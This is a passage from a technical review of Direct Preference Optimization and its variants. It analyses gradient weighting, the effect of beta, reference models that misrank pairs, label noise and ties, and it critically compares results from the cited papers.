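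In IPO, the corresponding gradient weight is proportional to 1/2 − m. The table compares the weights in DPO and IPO, each scaled to equal 1 at m = 0.

| Reward margin m | DPO's push | IPO's push |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1.96 | 9 |
| −1 | 1.46 | 3 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.54 | −1 |
| 4 | 0.04 | −7 |

When a margin is below its target, IPO's push grows in proportion to the shortfall, with no upper limit. If the margin exceeds the target, the push becomes negative, as the gradients in *3D-Properties* (2024) show, and IPO lowers the preferred answer relative to the rejected one until the margin is back at the target. In DPO, the margin cannot reverse a pair's update.

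However, one target can't suit every pair. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a pair should have a margin of 2.94 if 95% of people agree on it, and 0.2 if 55% do. IPO's target is 0.5 in both cases. The target is also relative to the reference model, so a pair can have zero IPO loss and still be misranked, as Chen and colleagues show.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested both losses on toy problems without a language model. One problem had three possible answers with a consistent order of preference. DPO ended up always choosing the top answer at every τ they tried, while IPO stayed close to the reference policy when τ was large.

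Xu and colleagues found a similar contrast in language models. They report the gap h without multiplying it by β. After 2,000 steps on Qwen3-8B, DPO's gap had reached 1,540, while IPO's fluctuated around its target of 5. In six other models, DPO's gap grew to between 204 and 629, while IPO's stayed near 5. IPO was less precise on other datasets, where its final gap ranged from about 0 to 8.5.

Their theory predicts that the DPO margin of an isolated pair grows only with the logarithm of training time, which is hard to reconcile with the size of the Qwen3 result. At β = 0.1, a gap of 1,540 is a reward margin of 154, which corresponds to a weight of about 10⁻⁶⁷. A pair's own updates would have become negligible long before the gap grew that large. Updates from other pairs probably produced most of the gap, perhaps helped by the optimiser, which can enlarge small gradients.

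IPO keeps margins finite, but in these experiments DPO scored 0.9 to 1.6 points higher on IFEval, a test of instruction following, for all three models tested. IPO scored within about a point of supervised fine-tuning alone. But Xu and colleagues used a default τ of 0.1, and a different target margin might have worked better.

### How β changes the fading

β appears twice in DPO's gradient, once as a multiplier and once inside the margin. *ξ-DPO* (2026) shows, for a length-normalised version of the loss, that β therefore changes both the overall scale of the updates and how they are shared among pairs.

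The effect inside the margin is simple. A larger β makes weights fade after a smaller change in log-probabilities.

| β | Rise in the log-probability gap that cuts the weight to 0.25 | Rise that cuts it to 0.018 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 110 | 400 |
| 0.1 | 11 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 8 |

Rafailov and colleagues set β to 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation, so in their summarisation runs a pair's weight faded after a fifth of the change in the log-probability gap between the two responses that the default would require.

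*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) notes that a larger β strengthens updates on pairs with negative margins and weakens updates on pairs with positive ones. The weakening occurs only at reward margins above about 1.28, because below that point the effect of multiplying the update by a larger β outweighs the faster fading. For a pair whose log-probability gap has risen by 20, increasing β from 0.01 to 0.1 makes the update 2.6 times stronger, but increasing β further to 0.5 makes the update about 500 times weaker.

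Kruzhilov points out that the slope of IPO's loss at a margin of zero is −1/β, so lowering β strengthens IPO's first updates, whereas it weakens DPO's.

The multiplier may matter less than these figures suggest, because Adam, a widely used optimiser, divides each update by a running average of recent gradient sizes, which mostly cancels any factor shared by every pair. β still affects the pairs' relative weights. When β is very small, the weights stay close to one half until log-probabilities have changed a great deal, and until then DPO behaves much like the unweighted baseline that produced gibberish.

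## When the reference model already prefers the rejected answer

If the reference model strongly favours the rejected answer, a pair's gradient weight can fall close to zero while the policy still favours that answer. The usual metrics don't show this, because the loss falls, the margin is positive and the pair counts as correct in the reward accuracy.

### How far the loss must fall

Chen and colleagues prove a theorem that gives the exact loss at which a pair's ranking changes. Let c be the reference model's log-probability for the rejected answer minus its log-probability for the preferred one, so that c is positive when the reference model ranks the pair wrongly. The policy ranks the pair correctly if and only if

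loss on the pair ≤ −log σ(βc)

To prove this, let g be the policy's log-probability gap. The reference model's gap is −c, so the reward margin is β(g + c). The policy ranks the pair correctly when g is at least zero, or equivalently when the margin is at least βc. The loss, −log σ(margin), always falls as the margin grows, so this is equivalent to a loss of at most −log σ(βc).

The earlier example pair has c = 20 and β = 0.1. Its loss starts at 0.69 and must fall to 0.127 before the ranking changes. By then the gradient weight has dropped from 0.5 to 0.119.

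The table shows how quickly this gets harder as c grows. Its last column estimates how much longer a pair takes to reach the correct ranking than it would if its weight stayed at one half. The estimate assumes that the pair trains alone and its gradients keep the same length. The margin m then grows at a rate proportional to σ(−m), so growing from 0 to m takes time proportional to m + e^m − 1, compared with 2m at a constant weight.

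| c, at β = 0.1 | Loss at which the ranking changes | Gradient weight at that point | Training time relative to a constant weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.474 | 0.378 | 1.1 times |
| 20 | 0.127 | 0.119 | 2.1 times |
| 50 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 | 15 times |
| 100 | 0.000045 | 0.000045 | 1,100 times |

Chen and colleagues conclude that even mild ranking errors in the reference model can effectively prevent DPO from learning the right ranking. The table supports this for large errors but not for mild ones. At c = 5, where the reference model makes the rejected answer about 150 times more probable, fading barely slows the correction. At c = 100, a pair's own updates would in practice never flip its ranking, although updates from other pairs might.

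The loss needed to flip a pair's ranking depends on the product βc. With β at 0.01, the loss on a pair with c = 100 only has to fall to 0.31, and the pair's weight at that point is still 0.27. The log-probabilities have to change by the same amount whatever β is, but with a small β the pair keeps more of its influence.

The theorem also applies to pairs that the reference model ranks correctly. If c is −20, the policy keeps the right ranking until the loss rises above 2.13, three times its starting value. A pair's loss, whether high or low, therefore doesn't show by itself whether the policy ranks the pair correctly.

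Chen and colleagues plot the loss of 1,000 training pairs against c at the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. The theorem's threshold necessarily separates correctly ranked pairs from incorrectly ranked ones exactly. The reference model had already ranked most of the correct pairs correctly, which fits the low rate at which training corrected wrong rankings in the same runs.

The problem is worse with IPO. With τ at 0.1, its target is a rise of 5 in the log-probability gap, so any pair with c above 5 is still misranked when its loss reaches zero. The pair in the worked example would stop at a gap of −15. Chen and colleagues suggest setting a separate target for each pair based on its reference log-ratio, and two later methods develop this idea.

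### How many pairs are affected

Yang and colleagues ask whether a policy that solved the penalised RLHF objective perfectly would rank each pair correctly. By the formula for the best policy's log-probability gap, it does so only if

reference log-ratio > −(reward difference) / β

They found that 45.5% of pairs in a version of UltraFeedback violate this condition for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with β at 0.1. They take this as evidence that DPO and RLHF optimise different objectives on nearly half the data.

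The 45.5% figure is mostly a count of pairs that the reference model misranks. The reward term, the reward difference divided by β, averages only 0.20, while the reference log-ratios have a standard deviation of 46.69. If the log-ratios roughly follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.20 changes whether the condition holds for about one pair in 600. Yang and colleagues' other measurements agree. For example, a reference model they deliberately made worse misranks 53.2% of pairs and violates the condition on 52.9%. A model whose probabilities were unrelated to the labels would misrank about half the pairs, so 45.5% is slightly better than chance.

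The reward term is small because of the scale of the rewards. At β = 0.1, an average reward term of 0.20 implies a reward difference of 0.02, which under Bradley-Terry means 50.5% of people prefer the better answer. Preferences in real data are surely stronger. The rewards probably came from ArmoRM, the explicit reward model this version of the dataset is named after, and its scores may not be on the Bradley-Terry scale.

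The next table gives the estimated share of violations for other reward differences. The estimates assume a bell curve with the reported spread, centred so that the first entry matches the measured 45.5%.

| People who prefer the better answer | Reward difference | Pairs violating the condition, β = 0.1 | Pairs violating the condition, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50.5% | 0.02 | 45.5% | 44% |
| 75% | 1.10 | 37% | 0.7% |
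| 95% | 2.94 | 23% | Almost none |

By these rough estimates, the share could be anywhere from almost none to nearly half, depending on the reward scale and β. At β = 0.1, a common setting, the problem remains substantial even if people mostly agree.

Answer length affects the count too. The condition uses the log-probabilities of whole answers, and in the worked pair each token contributes −2 to −2.5. At that rate, a 20-token difference in length shifts the log-ratio by 40 to 50, about one standard deviation. Many of the violations may therefore be pairs in which the preferred answer is simply longer.

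*Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also counts misranked pairs, using three versions of Llama 3 8B as reference models. The stronger versions misranked fewer UltraFeedback pairs, but even one trained with SimPO misranked about 45%. Answer length may explain much of that remainder, because SimPO trains a model to rank answers by their average probability per token, while this count ranks them by the probability of the whole answer. DPO also uses whole-answer probabilities, so choosing a better reference model doesn't remove the problem for DPO.

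### Whether the condition separates DPO from RLHF

Yang and colleagues make the stronger claim that DPO and RLHF optimise equivalent objectives if and only if every pair meets the condition. To prove the "only if" part, they take the best RLHF policy, raise its log-probability gap on a pair that violates the condition, and show that the DPO loss falls, so the best RLHF policy does not minimise the DPO loss.

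This step relies only on the loss falling as the margin grows, so it applies equally to a pair that meets the condition. DPO and RLHF differ because the label is fixed, which lets DPO keep lowering the loss by raising the margin, whatever the reference model prefers. If the data instead contain votes in their true proportions, Chen and colleagues' formula for the ideal policy shows that the two methods have the same optimum, whether or not a pair meets the condition. The condition therefore determines whether the best policy ranks a pair correctly, but not whether the two methods agree on the best policy.

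Kong et al. give another reason to doubt that the equivalence holds in practice. In *Common Learning Constraints Alter Interpretations of Direct Preference Optimization*, they argue that the constraints of real training can obscure it, and they derive DPO without relying on it.

When the best policy misranks a pair, that may also be the intended result of the objective, as Yang and colleagues accept for RLHF. In the worked pair, if 75% of people choose the preferred answer, the best policy's gap is −20 + 11 = −9, which still makes the rejected answer about 8,000 times more probable. They object that DPO's loss curve doesn't show that anything is wrong, whereas RLHF's trade-off is explicit, so developers can adjust β or improve the reward model.

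But DPO has the same β. Halving it to 0.05 would double the reward term to 22, and the pair in the worked example would then be ranked correctly at the optimum. The loss and reward margins alone don't show which pairs are misranked, but developers can count those pairs during training from log-probabilities that DPO already computes.

This defence of DPO is limited, though, because with only one label per pair, which wrong rankings remain depends largely on when training stops rather than on a deliberate trade-off.

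### Constrained Preference Optimization

Yang and colleagues propose a method called Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO), which adds a third term to the RLHF objective: γ times the policy's average log-probability gap on the preference pairs. This rewards the policy directly for ranking pairs correctly. The derivative of log π is 1/π, so inverse probabilities appear in the equation for the best policy. The researchers replace the unknown best policy's probabilities with the reference model's, which leads to the loss

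−log σ( reward margin − γ · [1/π_ref(preferred) + 1/π_ref(rejected)] )

The subtracted term is meant to be larger for pairs with low probabilities under the reference model, so that these pairs affect training for longer. The main experiments use γ = 0.25.

This formula is unusable with the probabilities of whole answers. In the worked pair, the inverse probabilities are e^120 and e^100, and the subtracted term is about 3 × 10⁵¹, which is too large for the 32-bit numbers that training code commonly uses. Even with more precise arithmetic, every pair's weight would stay at 1, so training would push on all pairs equally and indefinitely, much like the unweighted baseline that produced gibberish.

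Neither the printed loss nor the printed algorithm includes any normalisation, but the experiments suggest that the code differs from both. If every weight were stuck at 1, changing γ would have no effect, but win rates were about 26% at γ = 0.10 and 0.15, and 31–34% at values from 0.20 to 0.40. The table compares three possible readings for the worked pair, assuming that 75% of people prefer the preferred answer.

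| Reading of the inverse probabilities | Amount subtracted from the margin | Best policy's log-probability gap |
|---|---|---|
| Whole answers, as printed | About 3 × 10⁵¹ | About 3 × 10⁵² |
| Per-token averages | 4.9 | +40 |
| Each one replaced by 1 | 0.5 | −4 |

The last reading, which matches the constant 2γ in the paper's comparison of CPO with margin-based ranking losses, would leave the worked pair misranked, while the per-token reading would correct the ranking by a wide margin. The two readings describe very different methods, so it is hard to say what the experimental results below are evidence for.

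Yang and colleagues bound the error from substituting the reference model's probabilities, but the bound requires γ to be smaller than a fraction of the lowest answer probability. For the worked pair, γ would have to be below 10⁻⁵³. They acknowledge that the approximation is loose when probabilities are low, and argue that CPO's guarantee of correct rankings doesn't depend on it. That guarantee applies to the loss's ideal optimum with a large enough γ, not to the policy that an ordinary training run produces.

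### Training from a worse reference model

Yang and colleagues created worse reference models to test whether misranking by the reference model causes the damage. They set aside 20%, 30% or 40% of the data and fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on that portion's rejected answers. They then ran DPO and CPO from each of these models on the remaining pairs, with the labels unchanged.

The table gives results on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges whether a model's answers are better than a baseline's. The length-controlled win rate corrects for such judges' tendency to favour longer answers.

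| Data used to corrupt the reference | Pairs the reference misranks | DPO, length-controlled win rate | CPO, length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 53.2% | 17.2% | 27.6% |
| 30% | 56.9% | 15.5% | 27.4% |
| 40% | 60.1% | 16.0% | 24.3% |

CPO leads by 8 to 12 points in every row. Its lead was much smaller with the original reference model (26.6% to 25.1%), so CPO seems to help most when the starting model is poor. On Arena-Hard, which has harder prompts, CPO led by 32.6% to 28.9% with the original reference model.

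It is less clear that misranking is what hurt DPO. Fine-tuning on rejected answers also makes the model write worse answers, and DPO starts from that model. A method that pushes the model harder could therefore recover faster even if it had no special effect on misranked pairs. The preference data also shrinks from 80% to 60% of the original as corruption increases, though DPO did slightly better at 40% corruption than at 30%.

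The size of DPO's decline is also unknown, because GPT-4.1 judged the corrupted runs, while the 25.1% came from an older GPT-4 judge. Changing the judge alone raised CPO's score with the original reference from 26.6% to 34.0%. Measured against 34.0%, CPO also lost 6 to 10 points to the corruption.

Yang and colleagues also tracked the share of training pairs that had improved on the reference model but were still misranked. The share starts at zero because no pair has improved yet, rises early in training, and then falls as pairs reach the correct ranking. It falls quickly with CPO, but with DPO many pairs remain just short of a correct ranking, as expected from the fading weights.

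However, a pair can leave this group either because the policy learns the right ranking or because it falls back below the reference model's starting point. A falling share alone doesn't show which happened, so a plot of ranking accuracy would be a better test.

### Ignoring the reference model when it is wrong

Yuan and colleagues call the fading of weights on misranked pairs "premature satisfaction". Their method, Hybrid-DPO (HyPO), leaves the loss unchanged when the reference model ranks a pair correctly and otherwise treats the reference model as neutral:

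loss = −log σ( β · [policy's log-probability gap − max(0, reference log-ratio)] )

For the worked pair, the reference log-ratio of −20 becomes zero, so the weight depends only on how the policy ranks the two answers.

| Policy's log-probability gap | DPO weight | HyPO weight |
|---|---|---|
| −20 (start of training) | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| −10 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 0 (ranking changes) | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| +20 | 0.02 | 0.12 |

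HyPO speeds up DPO and also changes its optimum. If 75% of people prefer the preferred answer, HyPO's best gap for this pair is +11, compared with −9 for DPO and RLHF. Whether this is an improvement depends on why the reference model favoured the rejected answer. Ignoring the reference model makes sense if the rejected answer is fluent but false, but it discards useful information if that answer is merely short or the label is wrong. Under HyPO, the VPN pair, with its two-word rejected reply, would keep a weight of nearly 1 until its log-probability gap had risen by about 400. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their method may amplify label noise when the label is wrong and the reference model's preference is correct.

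The same fine-tuned Llama 3 8B was trained on UltraFeedback with DPO and with HyPO, using identical settings. HyPO raised ranking accuracy on evaluation pairs from 55.9% to 60.4%, and its answers beat DPO's in 55.9% of comparisons. Training took about the same time with both losses.

This is good evidence that premature fading does some harm but isn't the main cause of wrong rankings, since the policy still misranked about 40% of pairs with the fading removed. Length, noisy labels and the limits of one pass over the data are all plausible causes of the remaining errors.

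Yuan and colleagues report larger gains when they also use a SimPO-trained reference model and require the policy's gap to exceed the clipped reference gap by an extra 10. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Starting model | DPO | SimPO | HyPO, full recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned by the researchers | 22.6% | 27.3% | 32.8% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 35.1% | 38.4% | 38.9% |
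| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned by the researchers | 24.3% | 30.7% | 34.7% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 40.9% | 46.0% | 49.5% |

In a test that removed these additions from the two Llama models, the full recipe beat DPO by 8.9 points, averaged over raw and length-controlled win rates. Clipping the reference log-ratio accounted for 4.7 of those points. Most of the rest came from the better reference model, since the extra margin added only 0.1 points without that model and 1.5 points with it.

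Yang and colleagues arrived at the same loss from a different direction. Their second method, E-CPOC, requires the policy's log-probability gap to be at least γ on every pair. Without its smoothing, the loss simplifies to

−log σ( β · [policy's log-probability gap − max(γ, reference log-ratio)] )

This is HyPO with a threshold of γ instead of zero, and the smoothed versions of the two losses are also identical. Yang and colleagues left testing E-CPOC to future work, but they did test a baseline that clips the reference log-ratio at zero, which is HyPO's basic loss. Its length-controlled win rate on Llama-3-8B-Instruct was 23.9%, compared with 34.0% for CPO.

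That result appears to conflict with Yuan and colleagues' findings, but it doesn't contradict them. The newer judge scored the clipped baseline and the older one scored DPO, so the comparison doesn't show whether clipping did better or worse than DPO. Running DPO, HyPO and CPO with the same judge and reference model would answer that question.

### Penalising the reference model's own answer

Sun (2026), in *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization*, adds a third answer to the training data. For each prompt, the reference model writes an answer by always choosing its most probable next token. If the policy still misranks the preference pair, training makes this "greedy" answer less likely. The loss is

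DPO loss + λ · max(0, −g) · penalty

where g is the policy's log-probability gap. The extra term vanishes once the policy ranks the pair correctly. The most successful version of the penalty was

−(2/β_p) · log σ( −β_p · a − γ_p )

Here a is the policy's average log-probability per token for the greedy answer, and β_p and γ_p are settings separate from DPO's own β.

The pair in the worked example had a gap of −17 partway through training, so its penalty would count 17 times as much as that of a pair with a gap of −1. Because g uses whole-answer probabilities, differences in answer length can strongly affect these multipliers, even though the penalty uses a per-token average.

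Sun's method lowers the probability of the reference model's greedy answer rather than restoring the pair's own shrinking weight, in the hope that the reference model's usual outputs are part of the problem. This should help if the greedy answer shares the rejected answer's faults, but it may do harm if the greedy answer is good. Sun leaves telling these cases apart to future work.

The results on AlpacaEval 2 are nonetheless encouraging. The table gives length-controlled win rates and includes AlphaDPO, a variant that adapts the required margin to each pair.

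| Starting model | DPO | SimPO | AlphaDPO | DPO with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 41.8% | 44.0% | 41.5% | 46.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 66.9% | 73.1% | 74.9% | 78.2% |

The choice of penalty matters. On Llama, a version that measures the greedy answer's probability relative to the reference model reached 43.9%, while one that directly penalises each token's probability reached 41.4%, slightly below plain DPO.

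Some of the advantage may come from tuning, because Sun ranked the settings by their scores on AlpacaEval 2, the benchmark also used for the final comparison. On Llama, the fifth-best setting scored 43.5%, below SimPO. The lead on Gemma looks more secure, since the five best settings there all beat AlphaDPO by at least 1.9 points.

The experiments also don't establish that targeting misranked pairs helps. Sun compared several ways of scaling the penalty with the size of the ranking error, and even a constant penalty reached 45.2% on Llama. But every version applied the penalty only to misranked pairs. Applying it to all pairs would show whether the benefit comes from correcting the reference model's mistakes or from moving the policy away from the reference model's usual answers.

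## When the preference label is wrong or nearly a tie

A negative reward margin means that the policy's implicit reward disagrees with the label, but either could be wrong. DPO gives the pair a large gradient weight in both cases, which helps only if the label is right.

Suppose the policy has correctly learned that one answer beats another by a margin of 3. If the label is right, the pair has a weight of 0.047. If an annotator marked the wrong answer as preferred, the same pair has a margin of −3 and a weight of 0.953. One flipped label therefore offsets about twenty correct labels on similar pairs.

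If a share ε of the labels on similar pairs are flipped, the opposing pushes balance when (1 − ε) · σ(−m) = ε · σ(m), which gives

m = log((1 − ε) / ε)

Randomly flipped labels shrink margins without changing their sign, provided that most labels are right. Margins stop growing at 2.9 if 5% of labels are flipped, at 2.2 if 10% are, and at 1.4 if 20% are. These smaller margins can leave rankings wrong. The earlier example pair, with a reference log-ratio of −20, needs a margin above 2.0 before the policy ranks it correctly at β = 0.1. If more than about 12% of the labels on such pairs are flipped, the margin never reaches 2.0, even if everyone prefers the same answer.

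This calculation assumes that right and wrong labels fall on pairs similar enough for their effects to cancel out. A model that memorises individual pairs will instead learn each wrong label separately. Systematic errors don't cancel either. If annotators regularly mistake length for quality, the model learns to prefer length.

### How often labels are wrong

Preference datasets don't mark which labels are wrong, so most estimates of label error rely on how often people disagree. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes early RLHF work in which researchers comparing four answers agreed with each other about 60% of the time and with their paid labellers 38% or 46% of the time. Chance agreement was 25%. A later project worked more closely with its labellers and reached 77% agreement.

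Annotators can disagree about a pair without flipping the label, though. In a test reported in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), trained experts and members of the public judged 209 pairs and could call a tie. The two groups agreed on 70% of pairs and chose opposite winners on only 4.5%. In the remaining quarter, one group called a tie and the other picked a winner.

Agreement is similar or lower on several public datasets:

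- *UltraFeedback* (2023), the paper that introduced the dataset, compared GPT-4's judgements with those of three students on 400 pairs from four test sets. GPT-4 agreed with individual students 59.7% of the time and with their majority 68.6% of the time. Students agreed with each other about as often as with GPT-4.
- *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found diverging preferences in about 39% of the pairs in MultiPref, a set of 10,000 human-labelled pairs.
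- *RLTHF* (2025) reports that a model disagreed with 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% of those in a set of Reddit summaries. DPO improved more on the starting model when the researchers reversed those labels, so the reversals probably fixed more errors than they introduced. Some of the reversed labels must still have been right, so 25% is not an error rate.

*PORT* (2026) repeats an earlier estimate that 20–40% of annotations in common preference datasets contain errors. That range is plausible if it includes near-ties, but the upper end seems high for labels that clearly favor the worse response.

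Even one person's judgements can be unstable. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compared the scores that the same annotator gave to pairs of similar prompts. In the PRISM dataset, the median annotator's scores differed by at least 15 points on more than half of these pairs. In PluriHarms, they differed by that much on about a third. Some of these differences may be reasonable, since similar prompts can deserve different scores.

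Ties are a separate problem. *DPL* (Nath, Volozin and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4 rated the two answers about equally in roughly 17% of UltraFeedback pairs. If a dataset names a winner for such a pair, the choice is close to arbitrary. The ideal margin is zero, but DPO pushes the margin in favour of whichever answer is labelled "preferred".

### Flipping labels on purpose

Researchers usually measure the damage from wrong labels by swapping the preferred and rejected answers in a random share of the training pairs. *ROPO* (2024) points out that a single error rate is enough for both possible labels, because reversing the order of the answers also reverses the label.

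Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, trained Pythia 2.8B on HH-RLHF with up to 40% of labels flipped. DPO's reward accuracy on test pairs fell slowly at first and then faster:

| Training labels flipped | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward accuracy | 63.6% | 62.3% | 61.3% | 58.5% | 55.2% |

With GPT-4 as the judge, the model's win rate against the dataset's preferred answers fell from 54.4% with no added flips to 49.0% when 40% of the labels were flipped. The dataset already contained some wrong labels. If a quarter of the original labels were wrong, flipping 40% at random would bring the total to 45%, leaving very little signal.

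The effect of wrong labels is easier to test when a program defines which answer is better. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews, using a sentiment classifier as the true reward and dropping pairs with similar scores. After 1,000 steps, DPO's average reward was 0.99 with clean labels and 0.88 with 40% of labels flipped. With flipped labels, the standard deviation was 0.32, which is what we would expect if about one review in eight scored near zero and the rest near one. This suggests that the average didn't fall because every review became slightly less positive.

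Label noise can also do little harm. In *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024), raising the share of flipped labels from 10% to 30% on the Plasma Plan dataset only lowered DPO's win rate against PaLM 2-L from 83.0% to 79.6%. The starting model's win rate was 47.7%, so DPO kept most of its gain.

Random flips are probably easier to overcome than the errors people make. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) also tests flips that depend on answer length and create a bias towards shorter answers. Its method, GAPO, gives less weight to pairs whose margins are fragile under small changes to the model. On HH-RLHF, GAPO had higher reward accuracy than losses designed for noisy labels, with both kinds of flip.

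### Losses that allow for wrong labels

Chowdhury and colleagues compare two losses that take an assumed flip rate ε. Write L for the ordinary DPO loss on a pair as labelled, and L_rev for the loss with the two answers swapped. Conservative DPO (cDPO) applies label smoothing, which treats each label as probably but not certainly right:

cDPO loss = (1 − ε) · L + ε · L_rev

Their own method, robust DPO (rDPO), subtracts the second term and rescales:

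rDPO loss = [(1 − ε) · L − ε · L_rev] / (1 − 2ε)

The change of sign strongly affects the gradient weights, which are σ(−m) for DPO, σ(−m) − ε for cDPO, and σ(−m) + ε/(1 − 2ε) for rDPO. The table applies these formulas to pairs with a true margin of 3 when ε is 10% and 10% of labels really are flipped. A negative average push means training shrinks the margin.

| Loss | Weight if the label is right | Weight if it is flipped | Average push towards the better answer | Margin at which pushes balance |
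|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.047 | 0.953 | −0.053 | 2.2 |
| cDPO | −0.053 | 0.853 | −0.133 | 1.5 |
| rDPO | 0.172 | 1.078 | +0.047 | None |

cDPO limits overconfidence but doesn't undo the noise. Its smoothing acts like a second round of flips, so margins settle even lower than under DPO. rDPO's average push is exactly what DPO's would be if every label were right.

However, rDPO pushes harder on flipped pairs as well as correct ones, as Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge, and relies on the correct ones being more numerous. Its weight also never falls below ε/(1 − 2ε), so the loss on a single pair falls without limit as the margin grows. This partly restores the endless push that made unweighted training produce gibberish.

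rDPO's estimation error provably grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε), where ε is the fraction of preference labels that are flipped. Matching DPO's accuracy on clean data therefore takes about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs, which is 1.6 times as many at a 10% flip rate and 25 times as many at 40%. The sample-size result assumes a simplified policy, training answers that cover the relevant features well, and a known flip rate.

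In the film-review test with 40% of labels flipped, rDPO matched the clean-label result of 0.99, while cDPO scored 0.83, below plain DPO. On HH-RLHF with no added flips and ε set to 0.1, rDPO raised Llama 2 7B's win rate by 51.2% over the starting model's, compared with 45.8% for DPO and 39.2% for cDPO.

Wu and colleagues propose Dr. DPO, which needs no estimate of the flip rate. Its loss is

−β′ · log( average over pairs of exp(log σ(m) / β′) )

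At the default β′ = 1, this multiplies each pair's DPO weight by σ(m) and divides by the average σ(m). Pairs with margins of 3 and −3 then have equal weight, so a flipped label at −3 offsets one correct label at 3 instead of twenty. The table shows the HH-RLHF results.

| Loss | Accuracy, no added flips | Accuracy, 40% flipped | Win rate, no added flips | Win rate, 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
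| DPO | 63.6% | 55.2% | 54.4% | 49.0% |
| cDPO | 63.5% | 55.3% | 51.5% | 45.7% |
| rDPO | 64.4% | 57.1% | 52.2% | 53.5% |
| Dr. DPO | 66.2% | 58.8% | 56.7% | 61.7% |

Dr. DPO did best on every measure, but when 40% of the labels were flipped, its win rate rose by 5 points while its accuracy fell by 7. Wrong labels seem unlikely to improve a model's answers, so the win rates may be too noisy for precise comparisons.

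More recent tests are less favourable. Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, trained three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on UltraFeedback without added label flips. On AlpacaEval 2 prompts, cDPO beat plain DPO in 45–46% of comparisons and Dr. DPO did so in about 47%. Across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, Dr. DPO averaged 50.3% against DPO, which is essentially level. They also tested a method they call rDPO, but the paper they cite for it is about answer length, so it may not be the loss described here.

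cDPO's record is consistently poor. It also scored about 9 to 10 points below DPO on Plasma Plan, although that version used graded labels instead of a fixed ε.

### Penalising uncertain rewards

Houliston, Pace and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization*, use a separate estimate of uncertainty for each answer. They trained five reward models on different 90% portions of HH-RLHF and measured how much their scores varied. Call this uncertainty u. Their additive version changes the loss to

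−log σ( m + u(preferred) − u(rejected) )

An uncertain preferred answer reduces the pair's weight, but an uncertain rejected answer increases it. If the reward models are equally unsure about both answers, the terms cancel and the loss is the same as DPO's. The multiplicative version avoids this by scaling each implicit reward r separately:

−log σ( e^(u(preferred)/τ) · r(preferred) − e^(u(rejected)/τ) · r(rejected) )

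where τ controls the strength of the penalty. This amounts to giving uncertain answers a larger β. Houliston and colleagues describe their penalties as weakening updates on uncertain pairs, but the multiplicative one does the opposite at first. The pair's weight starts at one half as usual, and the extra factor makes the first update larger. As with any larger β, the update then fades sooner, which keeps the policy closer to the reference model on those answers.

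They tested both versions on GPT-2 Medium (355 million parameters). On 500 prompts, the average reward was −0.001 for DPO, 0.021 for the best additive setting and 0.099 for the best multiplicative setting, with standard errors of about 0.011. On the 50 prompts with the most uncertain answers, DPO averaged −0.271 and the same multiplicative setting averaged −0.083.

The same reward models, which were only 67% accurate on test pairs, supplied the penalties and scored the results. DPO itself barely improved on the starting model's score of −0.026. The experiment suggests that the multiplicative penalty can help a weak model, but it doesn't test how well either penalty handles labels known to be wrong.

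### Training on ties

Developers often drop near-ties before DPO, as the Llama 3 and Qwen2 teams did. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) studied what happens when ties stay in the training data.

They sampled 32 English translations of each Chinese sentence and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic measure of translation quality. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two different translations with the closest scores formed a tied pair. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter translation model on about 16,000 clear pairs, either alone or with a similar number of tied pairs. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of reward margins on new pairs at β = 0.1.

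| Training | Margin on clear pairs | Margin on tied pairs |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 8.2 ± 12.0 | 0.7 ± 13.2 |
| DPO, clear and tied pairs | 2.4 ± 3.3 | 0.4 ± 4.8 |
| DPO-RK, clear and tied pairs | 2.9 ± 4.3 | 0.0 ± 1.3 |
| DPO-D, clear and tied pairs | 4.6 ± 5.8 | 0.0 ± 2.0 |

After training on clear pairs only, the average margin on ties was close to zero, as it should be, but individual margins were very large in both directions. For most ties, the model gave one answer a near-100% chance of being preferred, and which answer it favoured was effectively random. Leaving ties out of the training data therefore avoids arbitrary labels but doesn't teach the model to give ties small margins.

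Including ties in ordinary DPO reduced this overconfidence, but it also shrank margins on clear pairs and made translations worse at nearly every distance from the reference model. The loss counts one response in each tie as the winner, so the arbitrary labels push the policy in conflicting directions and keep it near its starting point.

DPO-RK and DPO-D avoid this by treating ties as a third possible outcome. In DPO-RK, the loss on a clear pair is −log σ(m − α), and on a tied pair it is, apart from a constant,

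−log σ(m − α) − log σ(−m − α)

which is lowest at a margin of zero. Chen, Yang and colleagues set α to log 3, so that two equally good answers tie half the time. By this model's rule, a pair counts as tied if its margin is within about 0.85 of zero. The rule recognised 33% of ties after DPO on clear pairs, 62% after DPO on both kinds and 72% after DPO-RK. With ties included, DPO-RK and DPO-D performed about as well on the task as DPO on clear pairs alone, while staying closer to the reference model.

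### Whether to stress or discount misranked pairs

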